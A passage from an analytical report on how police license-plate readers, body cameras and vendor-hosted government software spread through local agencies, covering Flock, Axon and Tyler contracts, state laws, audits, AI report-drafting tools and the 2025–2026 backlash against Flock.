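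But most of these laws did little to restrict a national network. Flock's 30-day deletion period already satisfied the limits in Arkansas, Minnesota and Georgia. New Hampshire's three-minute limit, however, leaves almost nothing for another agency to search. California's law restricted sharing directly, and it took effect more than a year before Flock opened. The legislature had therefore acted in time, at least for cameras in California, but compliance with the law failed.

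The California State Auditor examined four agencies in a report published in February 2020: the police in Los Angeles and Fresno, and the sheriffs of Marin and Sacramento counties. None had a policy that met all the law's requirements, and Los Angeles had no plate-reader policy. The agencies had also failed to audit their officers' searches adequately. Three of them shared images widely through Vigilant without showing that they had considered whether each recipient needed them. The auditor also surveyed police and sheriffs across California and found that 70% used plate readers or planned to, but four agencies are too few to estimate how common these failures were statewide.

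Problems continued after the audit. In 2023, civil liberties groups wrote to 71 California agencies that they said were sharing plate data with other states, and the attorney general issued guidance that the law forbade such sharing. The El Cajon lawsuit followed two years later. In Mountain View, the law gave the police a clear reason to treat the nationwide setting as a violation, but it didn't prevent the setting from being switched on or reveal it at the time.

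Surveillance ordinances cover only a city's own technology, and cities have found even that difficult to review. Seattle passed one of the first such ordinances in 2013 and replaced it with a stronger one in 2017. San Diego's 2022 ordinance gave departments a year to bring existing technology to the council, but the city extended the deadline because there were hundreds of items to review. In March 2024, San Francisco voters loosened their city's ordinance to let the police use new technology for a year before submitting a policy for approval.

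An ordinance can also lead to informed approval. San Diego's privacy advisory board opposed a plan to put plate readers on streetlights in 2023, but the council approved it. The Berkeley Police Accountability Board's *Police Accountability Board Recommendations to Council* (2026) covered Flock, drones and fixed video cameras together, and included a review of compliance with the city's surveillance ordinance. The board also asked the council to consider the "cumulative surveillance architecture". This is closer to a decision about a combined system, though it covers only the part that Berkeley controls.

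### Britain's national network

In Britain, a plate-reader network spread without a specific law even though police coordinated it nationally. The association of chief police officers adopted a national strategy in 2005, with support from the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. Local forces still operated the cameras but sent the records to a national database under common standards. By about 2020, the database was receiving roughly 50 million records a day.

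Parliament never passed a law specifically creating the database. The police relied on their general powers and on data protection law. Tony Porter, the government's Surveillance Camera Commissioner from 2014 to 2020, repeatedly questioned this arrangement and called for a firmer legal basis. Parliament had created the commissioner's post in a 2012 law that also provided for a code of practice on surveillance cameras, but the commissioner could not fine a police force for ignoring the code.

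Other national rules did have some effect. In 2013, the Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, found that the police had acted unlawfully in Royston, a small town in Hertfordshire. They had placed cameras so that nobody could drive in or out without being recorded. The commissioner ordered the police to stop unless they could justify the scheme.

A network can therefore grow without a legislature's explicit approval even when buying is centralized. It is less clear whether Britain's network was ungoverned, because ministers who answered to a national parliament supported the system as a whole, and their support could count as a collective decision even without a vote. Federal agencies in the United States can also build networks with little public debate. The Drug Enforcement Administration began its own plate-reader program in 2008, and the public learned its size mainly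 from records released in 2015.

Decentralized buying does make a network harder to change afterwards. British police cut the normal retention period from two years to one through national standards that applied to every force. No American police body can do the same for thousands of local agencies, each with its own contract and settings.

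## Did body cameras spread the same way?

Body cameras are the case most likely to count against the claim. Few people outside policing asked for plate readers, but protesters, police chiefs and a president all called for body cameras, and some states eventually required them. If equipment can spread quickly through thousands of local agencies amid that much debate, then subscription pricing and decentralized procurement don't necessarily prevent a collective decision.

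The federal government first asked about body cameras in its 2013 survey, when 32% of local police departments gave them to at least some officers, according to Reaves. Hyland (2018) found in *Body-Worn Cameras in Law Enforcement Agencies, 2016* that 48% had acquired them by 2016, including departments that were only testing them. For the latest national survey, described in *Adopting and Implementing Body-Worn Cameras* (Henry, Rojek and colleagues, 2026), a Michigan State University team sent questionnaires to 2,500 police departments and sheriffs' offices in early 2025, and 699 (28%) replied.

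| Year | Share with body cameras | Who the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 32% | Local police departments | Reaves |
| 2016 | 48% | Local police departments | Hyland |
| 2020 | 62% | Local police departments | Federal survey, cited by Henry and colleagues |
| 2025 | 92% | Police and sheriffs who answered the survey | Henry and colleagues |

Sheriffs' offices followed a similar path, from 46% in 2016 to about 68% in 2020, according to Brooks.

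The 2025 figure is probably too high, because agencies with cameras had more reason to answer a survey about them. But even if the agencies that didn't reply had cameras only at the 2020 rate, the share for the whole sample would still be about 70%, so adoption has very likely kept growing.

Small departments adopted body cameras about as often as larger ones. In 2016, 48% of departments with one to four full-time officers had them, compared with 42% of those with 50 to 99. Plate readers, by contrast, had been rare in small departments before Flock. A department with four officers needs only four cameras to equip everyone, and the cameras are useful wherever officers meet the public.

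### Ferguson, federal money and state mandates

In August 2014, a police officer in Ferguson, Missouri, shot and killed Michael Brown, an unarmed 18-year-old. Witnesses disagreed about what had happened, and no camera had recorded the shooting. Brown's family called for every police officer to wear a body camera. By April 2015, 88% of Americans in an Economist/YouGov poll supported requiring them, according to Ballotpedia's *Police body camera use in the United States*.

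*The Evidence Base for Body-Worn Cameras*, in Police Chief Magazine, sets out the view that a crisis of legitimacy in policing drove adoption, and the dates fit. Agencies in the 2025 survey most often said they had started using cameras in 2015 and 2016, or between 2020 and 2022, after a Minneapolis officer killed George Floyd. But nearly a third of local departments had cameras before Ferguson. In 2013, a federal judge also ordered New York City to test them after ruling that its police were stopping and searching people unconstitutionally.

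Federal money followed public demand. In December 2014, President Obama proposed spending $75 million over three years to help departments buy 50,000 cameras. The Justice Department awarded the first grants, worth about $23 million, to 73 agencies in September 2015. Grants mattered less for body cameras than in the homeland security cases Crump describes. Henry and colleagues found that 60% of agencies with cameras had bought them without a grant. About 35% had used a grant, and about 16% had used a federal one. Federal grants may have mattered more to small departments. A separate federal program has given over $23.7 million to 850 small, rural and tribal agencies, or about $28,000 each.

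State mandates mostly came later. South Carolina passed the first in June 2015, two months after a bystander filmed an officer there shooting Walter Scott in the back, but the law let departments wait for state funding. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted seven states with mandates in 2021. Agencies in the 2025 survey identified 20, though some may have had other state requirements in mind. Since 62% of local departments already had cameras in 2020, most of these laws can explain adoption only among the remaining agencies.

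### Axon's free year

Taser International, which made most of the country's police stun guns, changed its name to Axon in April 2017. (Axon later replaced Flock in Denver.) On the same day, Axon (2017) offered every police officer in the United States a free body camera for a year, with training and unlimited storage. The company called procurement "a cumbersome, uncertain process" and argued that officers should test cameras before taxpayers paid for them. The same argument makes a cancellable subscription attractive, and it is reasonable if the department compares the results with something.

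When the year ended, a department could return the equipment or pay for it. News 9 (2017) reported a price of about $600 per officer for the camera and dock, plus roughly $80 a month per camera for storage. A department with nine officers would have paid about $14,000 in its first paid year, close to what Fulton agreed to pay annually for five plate readers. In many towns, a police chief or city manager could approve that amount without a tender. A city with 1,000 officers would have owed about $1.56 million, which would normally require a council vote.

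The offer excluded agencies where Axon was bidding in a competitive tender, since tender rules restrict contact between bidders and buyers. It therefore helped Axon most in departments that had not yet asked for bids. A year later, their officers would know Axon's system and much of their evidence would be stored in it, so a rival would need a much better product or price.

The offer probably did not greatly increase the number of departments with cameras. Two weeks after the announcement, Axon (2017) reported interest from hundreds of agencies, but some may not have signed up. Growth in the share of local departments with cameras also slowed, from about five percentage points a year between 2013 and 2016 to about 3.5 between 2016 and 2020. The offer may have had more effect on departments' choice of company.

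A free trial could also help Axon develop AI, a benefit that a police department might not consider. IAPP's *Axon's free offer to pave the way for AI development* reports that the company stood to acquire more video for its work on image-analysis software. Axon had just hired a specialist from Uber to lead its AI research, and civil liberties groups objected to the combination of more video and AI research.

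### Why the footage costs more than the camera

At the 2017 prices, total storage fees would exceed the cost of the camera and dock in the eighth month. Over five paid years, a department would spend $5,400 per officer, 89% of it on storage fees.

A police department buys a camera once, but the footage accumulates. Suppose each officer records 500 hours a year at two gigabytes an hour, or one terabyte a year. A department with twenty officers that keeps everything for three years then has to store 60 terabytes at any time. Keeping the footage for six months would cut this to ten. The department also needs software to find recordings, control who can watch them and show a court that nobody has altered them.

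Police in Clarksville, Indiana, had used body cameras since 2012 and kept ordinary footage for 30 days, at a cost of $5,000 to $10,000 a year. In 2016 a state law raised the minimum retention period to 190 days. The chief estimated that compliance would cost $50,000 to $100,000 in the first year and ended the program, the Associated Press reported.

Staff time adds to the cost of body cameras. When a member of the public requests a video, someone has to find it and blur faces or remove private information. Henry and colleagues asked agencies how long this would take for a 30-minute traffic stop that two officers had recorded. The most common answer, given by 41% of agencies, was one to two hours.

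Police departments knew that the recurring costs were high. Among agencies without cameras in 2016, 77% gave the cost of storing or disposing of video as a reason for not having them, slightly more than the 74% who gave the cost of the hardware. This doesn't fit well with the idea that a low initial price gets equipment approved by hiding later costs. But about a third of agencies with cameras told Hyland that the cameras had cost more than expected.

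### How a bundle makes it hard to leave

Axon now sells packages, priced per officer, that can combine a camera, storage, replacement cameras and a Taser. Axon (2026) told investors that subscriptions suit the way cities budget and let the company combine several products "into existing subscriptions". A department can therefore add a product, such as Axon's software for writing police reports, to a contract it already has.

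This creates lock-in, which makes it hard for a department to leave a vendor without spending money, retraining staff, or losing data and functions. Courts may need footage for years, so a department that changes vendors has to move its archive, along with the records of who handled each file, or keep paying the old vendor to store it. Local prosecutors may also be used to receiving evidence through the old system. A department that only wants a different camera may have to pay more for its Tasers, which have few substitutes, if it drops Axon's cameras.

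Axon's accounts suggest that the arrangement is profitable. The company earned $397 million from body cameras and accessories in 2025, and $1.2 billion from software and services, which include much more than video storage. Its annual recurring revenue, which Axon's *Form 10-K* defines as income from licenses, integration, warranties and storage, reached $1.3 billion. Existing subscribers spent 25% more than a year earlier, even after allowing for those who left. This increase doesn't prove that anyone felt trapped, because satisfied customers would also spend more.

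The contracts are also long. At the end of 2025, customers had committed to buy $9.9 billion of products and services that Axon had not yet delivered. The company expected to deliver 20% to 25% of this within a year and most of the rest over the following ten years. At the first year's pace, the backlog would last four to five years. A council that approves such a contract may not vote on it again before the next election, so opponents don't get a chance to stop it each time a yearly payment is due.

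Still, departments can leave. Axon warns investors that many customers may end their contracts early or fail to budget for them, and it names about thirty competitors in body and vehicle cameras. But a city may not get to keep the vendor it chose. New York City held a tender and picked Axon's rival Vievu, which Axon then bought in 2018. The Federal Trade Commission sued to undo the purchase but dropped the case in 2023.

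Far more agencies with cameras worry about the cost of the subscription than about whether the cameras are useful. In the 2025 survey, 70% of them were concerned about affording the future storage and management of their footage, and only 4% worried that the cameras weren't benefiting them as expected.

### Who decided what happens to the footage?

A vote to equip officers with cameras leaves open questions such as when they must record, who may watch the video, how long the department keeps it and what software may analyze it. The law professor Elizabeth Joh argued in 2017 that many departments had bought cameras and planned to settle these questions later. "With body cameras, procurement is policy", she wrote, because a vendor's design determines much of what the police can do with its product (Joh, in *Free Police Body Cameras Come With a Price*). For example, most body cameras save the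 seconds before an officer presses the record button. Whether those seconds include sound affects what a court can learn about how an encounter began.

The 2016 federal survey gives some support to the first part of Joh's argument. Its highlights report that about 86% of agencies with cameras had a formal policy, but that figure combines the 62.4% that had finished one with the 23.5% that were still writing one. The policies also covered some subjects much better than others. The table applies Hyland's figures to all agencies with cameras and counts draft policies.

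| Subject | Share of agencies with cameras whose policy covered it, 2016 |
|---|---|
| Transfer, storage or disposal of video | 75% |
| Which events officers must record | 72% |
| Whether officers may review footage | 55% |
| Release of unedited footage to the public | 46% |
| Telling people that they are being recorded | 39% |
| What staff must redact | 35% |

Agencies were more likely to have rules for running the system than for dealing with the people in the videos. The survey didn't cover software that analyzes footage. It recorded the policies agencies had in 2016, and agencies may have finished some of those after buying the cameras. Nineteen percent of the agencies were still running pilots, and they may have been right to test the cameras before settling the rules.

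Big cities often did better. New York's police published a draft policy in 2016 and received survey responses from more than 25,000 people before officers began wearing cameras the next year. Washington, D.C., began a pilot in 2014. Its council spent much of 2015 arguing with the mayor over public access to the footage, and passed rules before the police finished equipping patrol officers.

Federal grants also pushed agencies to write policies early. The Justice Department's main camera program withheld most of each grant until reviewers had approved the agency's policy. The reviewers used a checklist to check that the policy addressed each important subject, but generally let the agency decide what the policy said. For example, a department had to say whether officers could watch their own footage before writing a report, but could decide either way. This was a sensible way to make local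 officials think about the questions without imposing a national policy. However, it reached few agencies because most bought their cameras without federal money.

Joh's second point, that vendors make the decisions, seems too strong for rules that a department can change in its settings. In the 2025 survey, agencies said how long they would keep a video of a traffic stop that ended in a written warning. About 3% would delete it within a month, 58% would keep it between a month and a year, 31% for up to five years, and 3% indefinitely. The answers would vary less if all agencies had accepted one default, although the broad categories could hide some clustering. State laws probably explain part of the variation. Vendors' prices may also matter, since a department that pays a flat fee for unlimited storage saves no money by deleting footage sooner.

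Vendors have had much more influence over the software that analyzes footage. Oregon banned the use of face recognition on body camera video in 2015, and California did so for three years from 2020, but most states had no such law. A 2017 scorecard by the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of advocacy groups, examined the policies of 75 departments and found that most set no limit on searching footage with face recognition. In 2019, Axon announced, on the advice of its ethics board, that it would not put face recognition on its cameras. That decision affected far more police officers than Oregon's law, but no voter or legislature was involved, and the company could reverse it. In December 2025, Axon began testing face recognition on cameras worn by police in Edmonton, Canada.

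### Cameras spread before anyone knew whether they worked

When the first federal grants went out, the best-known evidence for body cameras was a trial in Rialto, California, a city with about 50 patrol officers. Police there used force about half as often on shifts with cameras, and complaints fell by almost 90% from the year before.

A much larger trial in Washington, D.C., however, detected no effect on the use of force or on complaints. Researchers working with the city government randomly assigned more than 2,000 officers to wear cameras or go without, and published the results in October 2017. Officers without cameras often worked alongside colleagues who had them, which could have hidden some of the benefit, but the researchers thought this unlikely to explain the result. By the time the results were published, about half of the country's police agencies had acquired cameras.

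Later research has not settled the question. A 2020 systematic review for the Campbell Collaboration combined 30 studies. It found that cameras had no consistent effect on the use of force, but that complaints against officers fell by about 17%. Complaints could have fallen because officers behaved better or because people with weak cases decided not to complain. The National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research agency, also called the evidence mixed and asked for more randomized trials, according to Police and Security News' *Research on Body-Worn Cameras and Law Enforcement* (2022).

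These results matter less to police departments than they might seem to, because departments seldom bought cameras mainly to reduce force. Only 34% of agencies gave that as a reason in 2016, while about 80% wanted better evidence, safer officers or fewer complaints. Nearly all of the agencies surveyed in 2025 said the cameras provided reliable evidence and protected officers from unwarranted complaints. The public debate had focused on police accountability, so a city could debate cameras at length and still buy them mainly for purposes it had barely discussed.

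### What this means for the four links

The low initial cost probably made approval easier in some small departments, especially when Axon charged nothing for a year. But there is little evidence that it generally kept elected officials out of the decision, and in states that required cameras, legislators made the decision.

Police agencies bought body cameras quickly, as the claim predicts. But public pressure explains the timing better than the way agencies paid does, since adoption rose after two police killings and slowed in the years around Axon's offer.

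Body camera purchases did not combine the way plate reader purchases did. Police in one town can't normally search another town's body camera footage, and most of it would be of no use to them. In Oates's terms, a body camera is closer to the drinking-water case, because it mainly affects people in the place that bought it. A city council or state legislature can therefore make most of the important decisions about it without waiting for Congress. Axon, rather than the police, gained national reach from the purchases, because it supplies thousands of agencies and one change to its software can affect many of them at once.

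Whether the last link holds, that a collective decision comes late or never, depends on the decision. South Carolina required cameras before most of its likely buyers had them, and other states required them later. Very few states decided what software could do with the footage, though they had years of public debate in which to raise the question.

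## How do new functions reach software that institutions already rent?

Axon can change what police do with body-camera footage long after a city has approved the cameras, because Axon controls the servers that store the footage and run the software that handles it. Payroll, permits, court records and emergency dispatch have also been moving to vendor-controlled servers, but much more slowly than police adopted plate readers.

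Tyler Technologies, a Texas company that sells all of these systems, describes the move in its reports to investors. Cities traditionally bought a permanent license, installed the software on their own machines and paid an annual maintenance fee. Under a subscription, Tyler hosts the software for a yearly fee. Most clients still ran the software in-house when Tyler published its annual report for 2017. The company began to favor the cloud version in its sales only in late 2019.

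| Year | Subscriptions as a share of new software contracts | Existing customers moving to a subscription |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 71% | |
| 2022 | 83% | |
| 2023 | 85% | Nearly 340 |
| 2024 | 88% | 415 |
| 2025 | 89% | 488 |

The first two rows come from Tyler Technologies' 2022 results, and the others from its annual reports for 2023, 2024 and 2025. The customer figures for 2023 and 2024 count signed agreements, while the 2025 figure counts customers that had converted.

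New buyers switched quickly, but customers who already owned their software did not. In 2025 they still paid Tyler $446 million in maintenance fees, only 4% less than the year before, although price increases offset some of the decline. According to Tyler Technologies' *June 2026 Investor News* (2026), the company expects to convert more than 85% of its maintenance revenue by 2030, and MarketBeat reports that Tyler expects moves by large clients to peak between 2027 and 2029. Even on that schedule, the change will have taken more than ten years from when Tyler began pushing it. These are one company's figures, so they can't show how fast local governments as a whole have moved.

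Slow conversion is weaker evidence against the claim about low initial cost than it appears, because a city that owns its license has already paid the large initial sum and saves nothing up front by subscribing. Tyler lists conversions among the main drivers of its revenue growth, which suggests that customers pay more each year after they switch.

New customers are a fairer test, because the subscription spares them the license fee. Tyler gained 612 new subscription clients in 2025 across its whole range, which includes software for school buses and property tax. Flock, with a much narrower range, had been adding nearly 1,000 communities a year. A low first payment isn't enough to make a product spread quickly.

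### Why cities keep old software

A police department can install license plate readers without removing anything, but a city that changes its payroll system has to move years of records into the new one, check them, retrain staff and still pay employees on time.

Woodbury County, Iowa, faced a one-off implementation cost of $462,327 when it replaced its financial and real estate software, according to Woodbury County's *Approval of Tyler Software Financial and Real Estate Conversion Project* (2018). The county board approved the project in April 2016 and had it back on the agenda in June 2018. A subscription would not have removed most of the implementation work. The vendor, Tyler, charges separately for setup, data conversion and training, whether a customer rents or owns the software.

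Cities therefore rarely replace these systems. In 2018 the City of Wilsonville, Oregon, decided to replace a finance system that it had begun installing in 2001. The city's code exempts software from competitive procurement, but the council still discussed a study of the options in July and voted in August.

Public safety customers have been the most cautious. In 2023, Tyler signed its first six agreements to move these customers' existing systems to the cloud. According to Insider Monkey's transcript of an earlier investor call, executives expected subscriptions to make up about 90% of the coming year's deals overall, but less than half of those in public safety. An outage at a dispatch center can lead to deaths, which probably explains some of the difference.

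The work of switching does more than long contracts to keep customers from leaving. Tyler's subscriptions can run for ten years but usually last one to three, so most customers regularly get a chance to leave. Only about 2% do each year, and at that rate it would take 34 years for half of them to leave. Some of those who stay must be satisfied, but even an unhappy customer has to weigh its complaints against the work of moving to a new system again.

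The vendor can also make staying on the old version less attractive. In April 2025, the court that handles traffic and civil cases in Clackamas County, Oregon, asked the county board to approve a three-year move to Tyler's cloud at $117,900 a year. The county's *Approval of a Purchase Order with Tyler Technologies* (2025) cites the trouble of maintaining local servers, the county's security requirements and new features that Tyler offered only in the cloud. The contract went to the elected commissioners even though court revenue would cover the cost.

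### Adding a function without a purchase

Under the contract that the Clackamas commissioners considered, Tyler agrees to supply the updates and enhancements that it makes generally available to subscribers, at no extra charge. The county has to stay on a supported version, and Tyler can require an update to fix a critical problem such as a security flaw. The contract defines future functions by reference to Tyler's current documentation, which the company can revise.

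These are sensible terms for routine maintenance, since nobody wants a board vote on every bug fix. But they also allow much larger changes:

1. A council or manager approves a service on the basis of what it does now.
2. The contract lets the vendor change the service while it runs.
3. The vendor adds a function to the version that its cloud customers share.
4. It decides whether the function starts switched on, and whether to charge for it.
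5. Employees find the function in a program they already use.

If the function is free, or the existing fee covers it, purchasing rules don't send it back to the people who approved the contract.

New functions also become cheaper to build when customers move to the cloud, because the vendor has fewer old versions to support. Tyler had 870 people in research and development at the end of 2024 and 1,368 a year later. The company attributes part of the increase to customers moving to the cloud and to the retirement of old versions.

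How much say the customer keeps depends on how the function arrives.

| How the function arrives | What the customer has to do | New purchase to approve | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched on by default | Notice it and switch it off | No | Flock's statewide search in Mountain View |
| Free, but off until chosen | Have an administrator switch it on | No | Flock's audit tool when it launched in April 2026 |
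| Paid addition | Sign an order or amend the contract | Yes, though it may fall below a cost threshold | Crime-analysis software in Palm Springs, which the council approved |
| Part of a higher tier | Upgrade once | For the tier, but not for functions added later | Axon's AI Era Plan of October 2024, which covers current and future AI products |

Higher subscription tiers are an easily overlooked way for new functions to arrive. A council votes before approving one and can ask as many questions as it likes, but some of the functions it is paying for don't exist yet.

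Switching a function off can be difficult too. Johnson and colleagues interviewed 19 city employees, six of whom described struggling to disable AI features that vendors had built into software their cities depended on, including office programs. Two said a vendor had refused to let the city opt out of new AI features, and three said a vendor had refused to exempt the city's data from AI training. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker. A city can drop a video-meeting service much more easily than its payroll system.

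The National Policing Institute and Microsoft brought together leaders from 13 police agencies to discuss AI. Several of these leaders had also discovered AI in work processes where their agencies had never formally approved it, according to City Journal's *Police Tech's PR Problem* (2026). All 13 agencies had AI in some form, but two-fifths had trained nobody in it. Agencies that agreed to discuss AI are a poor guide to how common unapproved AI is nationally, and some of what the leaders found may have come from employees using free tools rather than from vendors' updates.

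The agreement that Flock proposed to Berkeley, California, in March 2026 would have given the company even more freedom than Tyler has in Clackamas. Section 2.4 would have let Flock make any upgrade it considered necessary to stay competitive, without the city's consent. The Berkeley Police Accountability Board argued that the same kind of term had allowed Flock to switch on wider searches in Mountain View. Bel Aire could have quit its contract for $350 a camera, but Berkeley could not have left just because it disliked a change. It could have ended the contract only if Flock committed a material breach and failed to fix it within 30 days, or if the company became insolvent or stopped doing business.

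An update to court software has a more limited effect than an update to a plate-reader network. Tyler's contract with Clackamas prevents other customers from accessing the county's data, so a new function changes only how the county's court handles its own cases. When Flock adds a search function to pooled records, it also changes what police elsewhere can learn about a town's residents.

### Flock's AI search tools

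Plate readers photograph the whole rear of a car and often its surroundings. Flock's FreeForm tool, which police were using by 2025, lets an officer search those images by typing a description instead of a plate number. Public records show that officers have used FreeForm to look for people by race, clothing, tattoos and apparent political views, although Flock says its readers focus on vehicles, not people.

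FreeForm works with existing cameras, and a city whose contract covers it has nothing more to buy. A council that approved license plate readers could therefore find that its police can also use them to search for people, even though the council never voted on the change. Many surveillance ordinances would require a vote, because they cover both new equipment and new uses of existing equipment. But someone has to recognize that an update amounts to a new use, and the police department is usually the first to see the update.

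Nova, which Flock was developing in 2025, combines plate records with public records and data sold by companies so that police can trace a particular person. In May 2025, the news site 404 Media reported that some agencies already had early access and that Flock planned to include information from data breaches. Flock dropped the breach data after the report. Nova is a separate platform, so a department would normally need a new order or an amended contract to get it. If early access was free, agencies would have avoided that step, as they do with other free trials.

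Wired reported in August 2026 on a more ambitious product called OS Investigate, after finding some of its code and sample prompts on publicly accessible Flock login pages. The software can draw on plate scans, arrest records, dispatch logs and commercial databases that contain Social Security numbers. One command produces a "workup" on a person, which can include relatives and online accounts. Other prompts searched for a behavior, such as visiting three or more shops within three days, instead of starting with a suspect. Flock said the product was still in development and that a small group of police agencies was testing it.

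OS Investigate does not yet count as a function that has spread. Who decides whether an agency gets it will depend largely on how Flock sells it. If Flock charged extra for it, each city would have to place a new order, and the larger orders would probably go before a council. If Flock released it as a free update, it could reach thousands of agencies under contracts they signed for cameras.

Flock doesn't always go through with its plans. In October 2025 it announced that its gunshot detectors would also listen for human distress, and its advertising showed police receiving an alert when a device detected screaming. Flock abandoned the plan in July 2026 after months of criticism. No city had to vote it down, but the public could object only because Flock had announced it in advance.

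### Police reports drafted from body-camera audio

Axon launched Draft One in April 2024. The software transcribes the audio from an officer's body camera, and a language model turns the transcript into a draft report with gaps for the officer to fill in. The officer then edits and signs the report. Because the original version used only audio, it missed anything the officer saw but didn't mention aloud.

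Departments could add Draft One to an existing Axon contract or get it through the AI Era Plan. Either way there was a purchase to approve, though a small department's order could fall below the local cost threshold.

Early users of Draft One, Axon's AI tool for drafting police reports, set very different limits on it. The Associated Press reported in August 2024 that police in Oklahoma City, on the advice of prosecutors, used it only for minor incidents that didn't lead to an arrest. Officers in Lafayette, Indiana, and Fort Collins, Colorado, could use it for any kind of case. Police chiefs and prosecutors seem to have decided these limits more than councils did.

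Total use is hard to measure because a finished report may contain no sign that AI helped to write it. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, could identify more than 3,000 reports written with Axon's Draft One from December 2024 to March 2025 only because it required deputies to include a sentence disclosing the software's use. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained that figure for an investigation it published in July 2025, which found that Axon gave departments no simple way to list every report the software had helped to write.

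Axon advertised that its AI tool cut the time officers in Fort Collins spent writing reports by 82%. In the best early study, Ian Adams and colleagues ran a randomized trial with 85 officers in Manchester, New Hampshire, and compared 755 reports. Officers with the tool took about as long as those without it. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, also saw no clear saving in a three-month trial and decided not to buy the product. Officers still had to check each draft and add details missing from the camera's audio.

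These results are from 2024 and early 2025, and language models have improved greatly since then. A better model should leave fewer errors to correct, but officers will still need time to read each draft carefully. If they stop doing so, the software will seem to save more time, but the reports will be less reliable.

A department might still want the product if it made reports clearer or if officers disliked writing them. But police began to adopt it before independent researchers had tested the main claim made for it, as happened with plate readers and body cameras.

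In the version that EFF examined, Axon's Draft One did not keep the AI's original text after an officer had copied the edited report into the department's records system and closed the window. An Axon product manager told police that the company designed it this way to avoid creating "disclosure headaches" for its customers.

Axon argues that police have never had to keep rough drafts, and that the officer who signs a report is responsible for every word. That is reasonable when the officer wrote the draft, but if software wrote it, a defense lawyer who finds a false statement may need to know whether the officer made the mistake or failed to notice it. The recording can show that the statement is wrong, but not whether the error came from the officer or the software.

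Utah and California were quick to regulate police reports written with the help of AI. A 2025 Utah law requires police agencies to have a policy on generative AI. These reports must carry a notice, and the officer must certify that he or she has checked the text. California's stricter law, in force since January 2026, requires the report to name the program and the agency to keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the report. The agency must also record who used the AI and which footage the draft came from.

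Utah's rules took effect about 13 months after Draft One went on sale, and California's about 20 months after. Most states took much longer to regulate plate readers, so this counts against the idea that legislators always act late. Defense lawyers have reason to oppose a product that shapes evidence in criminal trials, and legislators didn't need to understand a national network to see the problem. A state can also address most of the problem alone, since its own courts use most of the reports.

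Prosecutors can act even faster. In September 2024, five months after the launch, the prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, told police it would not accept reports written with AI. An elected prosecutor handles felony cases from every police department in the county, so one decision covered dozens of agencies, whatever their contracts allowed.

Vendors' ability to update their software also makes such laws easier to follow. Once a vendor has built a way to store drafts for California, it can offer the same function to every other customer at little extra cost, though it is less certain that departments elsewhere would switch it on.

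### When the update is a safeguard

Vendors argue that central updates protect customers who cannot protect themselves. Small governments struggle to hire IT staff, and Tyler warns investors that attackers have exploited weaknesses in systems that clients run in-house. A cloud vendor can fix a flaw once for all its customers, while a town that had to approve each fix would leave its systems and its residents' data exposed for longer.

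Flock's August 2026 changes are the strongest example, because they restricted customers as well as serving them. In April the company had launched Audit Assistance, which looks for suspicious searches. According to Techlicious (2026), it can flag an officer who looks up the same plate under several case numbers, so a supervisor can ask why. The sheriff of Bibb County, Georgia, credited the tool with exposing three former deputies, who were arrested that August on accusations of using Flock to track people they had relationships with.

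The tool was optional at first, and after 16 weeks just over a third of customers had switched it on. Langley (2026) then announced in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* that all police customers would have to adopt it by the end of the year. Fortune (2026) reports that when the system detects abnormal behavior, it will lock the user out until the agency has reviewed the case. Officers will also have to enter a case code for every search. They can skip the code in an emergency, but the system will flag the search for review.

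A third in 16 weeks is quick for an optional feature. But the departments that ignore an audit tool are probably the ones whose officers most need auditing, and persuading thousands of them one at a time could have taken years. A town council can make its own police use the tool, but Flock could also require it of the other departments that search the town's cameras, and did so with a single decision.

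Flock had used this power before. In December 2025 it began requiring an offense type for every search, according to *Update to California Agencies from Flock Safety*, a letter from Colwell, a Flock executive.

The new safeguards have limits. Each agency reviews its own officers, so the tool is unlikely to stop a search that the agency approves of, even if the town that owns the camera objects. A case code records the reason an officer gives, which may be false. EFF wants police to get a warrant before searching past records, and it asks in *Too Little, Too Late* (2026) what would stop Flock from reversing the changes. Very little would prevent a reversal under terms like those proposed in Berkeley.

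Flock also chose which safeguards to impose. It cut its standard storage period for plate records from 30 days to seven, but existing customers keep their current period. Langley calls those periods "democratically approved", although 30 days was Flock's own default and some towns never voted on their cameras. ACLU's *Despite New Updates, Flock’s Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat* notes that agencies can still set a longer period if local policy allows it. Flock encourages customers to accept seven days by offering those who do a free tool for preserving evidence.

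Andrew Wheeler, a data scientist who has worked with police and is cited in City Journal, points out that deleting records early can hamper a long murder investigation but won't stop an officer from looking up a former partner every week. He would keep the records longer and require a warrant to search them.

The audit tool may prove useful, but making it mandatory was not a collective decision. Flock is accountable to its owners and, less directly, to its paying customers, but not to drivers whose towns refused the cameras.

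Berkeley's oversight board proposed requiring Flock to get the city's written consent before activating or changing any feature that affects access to data. Most ordinary security fixes could go ahead without consent. But the clause might also have let a city delay the audit tool, because locking out a suspicious user affects access to data. If thousands of agencies had such a clause, each could refuse new checks on its own officers as well as new ways to search its records.

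## Can a collective decision still be made after the technology has spread?

Berkeley's board wanted to bargain with Flock over future updates, but many other places dropped the company during 2025 and 2026. Those departures are important evidence about the claim, because a late decision does less harm if people can still undo the earlier spread.

### How the backlash grew

Cox (2026), in *Flock to Layoff More Than a Quarter of Staff*, traces the controversy to two reports that his news site, 404 Media, published in 2025. The first found that local police were searching Flock's network on behalf of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). The second found that a Texas officer had searched 83,000 cameras nationwide, some in states where abortion is legal, for a woman who had an abortion. The local sheriff denied that the case concerned an abortion, but a detective's affidavit described a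 death investigation of the fetus and a discussion with prosecutors about charging the woman.

Cities then checked who had been searching their cameras. According to the Berkeley Police Accountability Board, the city's police found in July 2025 that outside agencies had entered "ICE" and "CBP" (Customs and Border Protection) as search terms. In August, an audit by the Illinois Secretary of State found that Flock had broken state law by giving CBP access. Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, had denied that the company had federal contracts. Michigan Public's *Why some cities are ditching their Flock license plate readers* (2026) reports that he then acknowledged trial programs with CBP and another branch of the Department of Homeland Security. Flock has since ended both programs.

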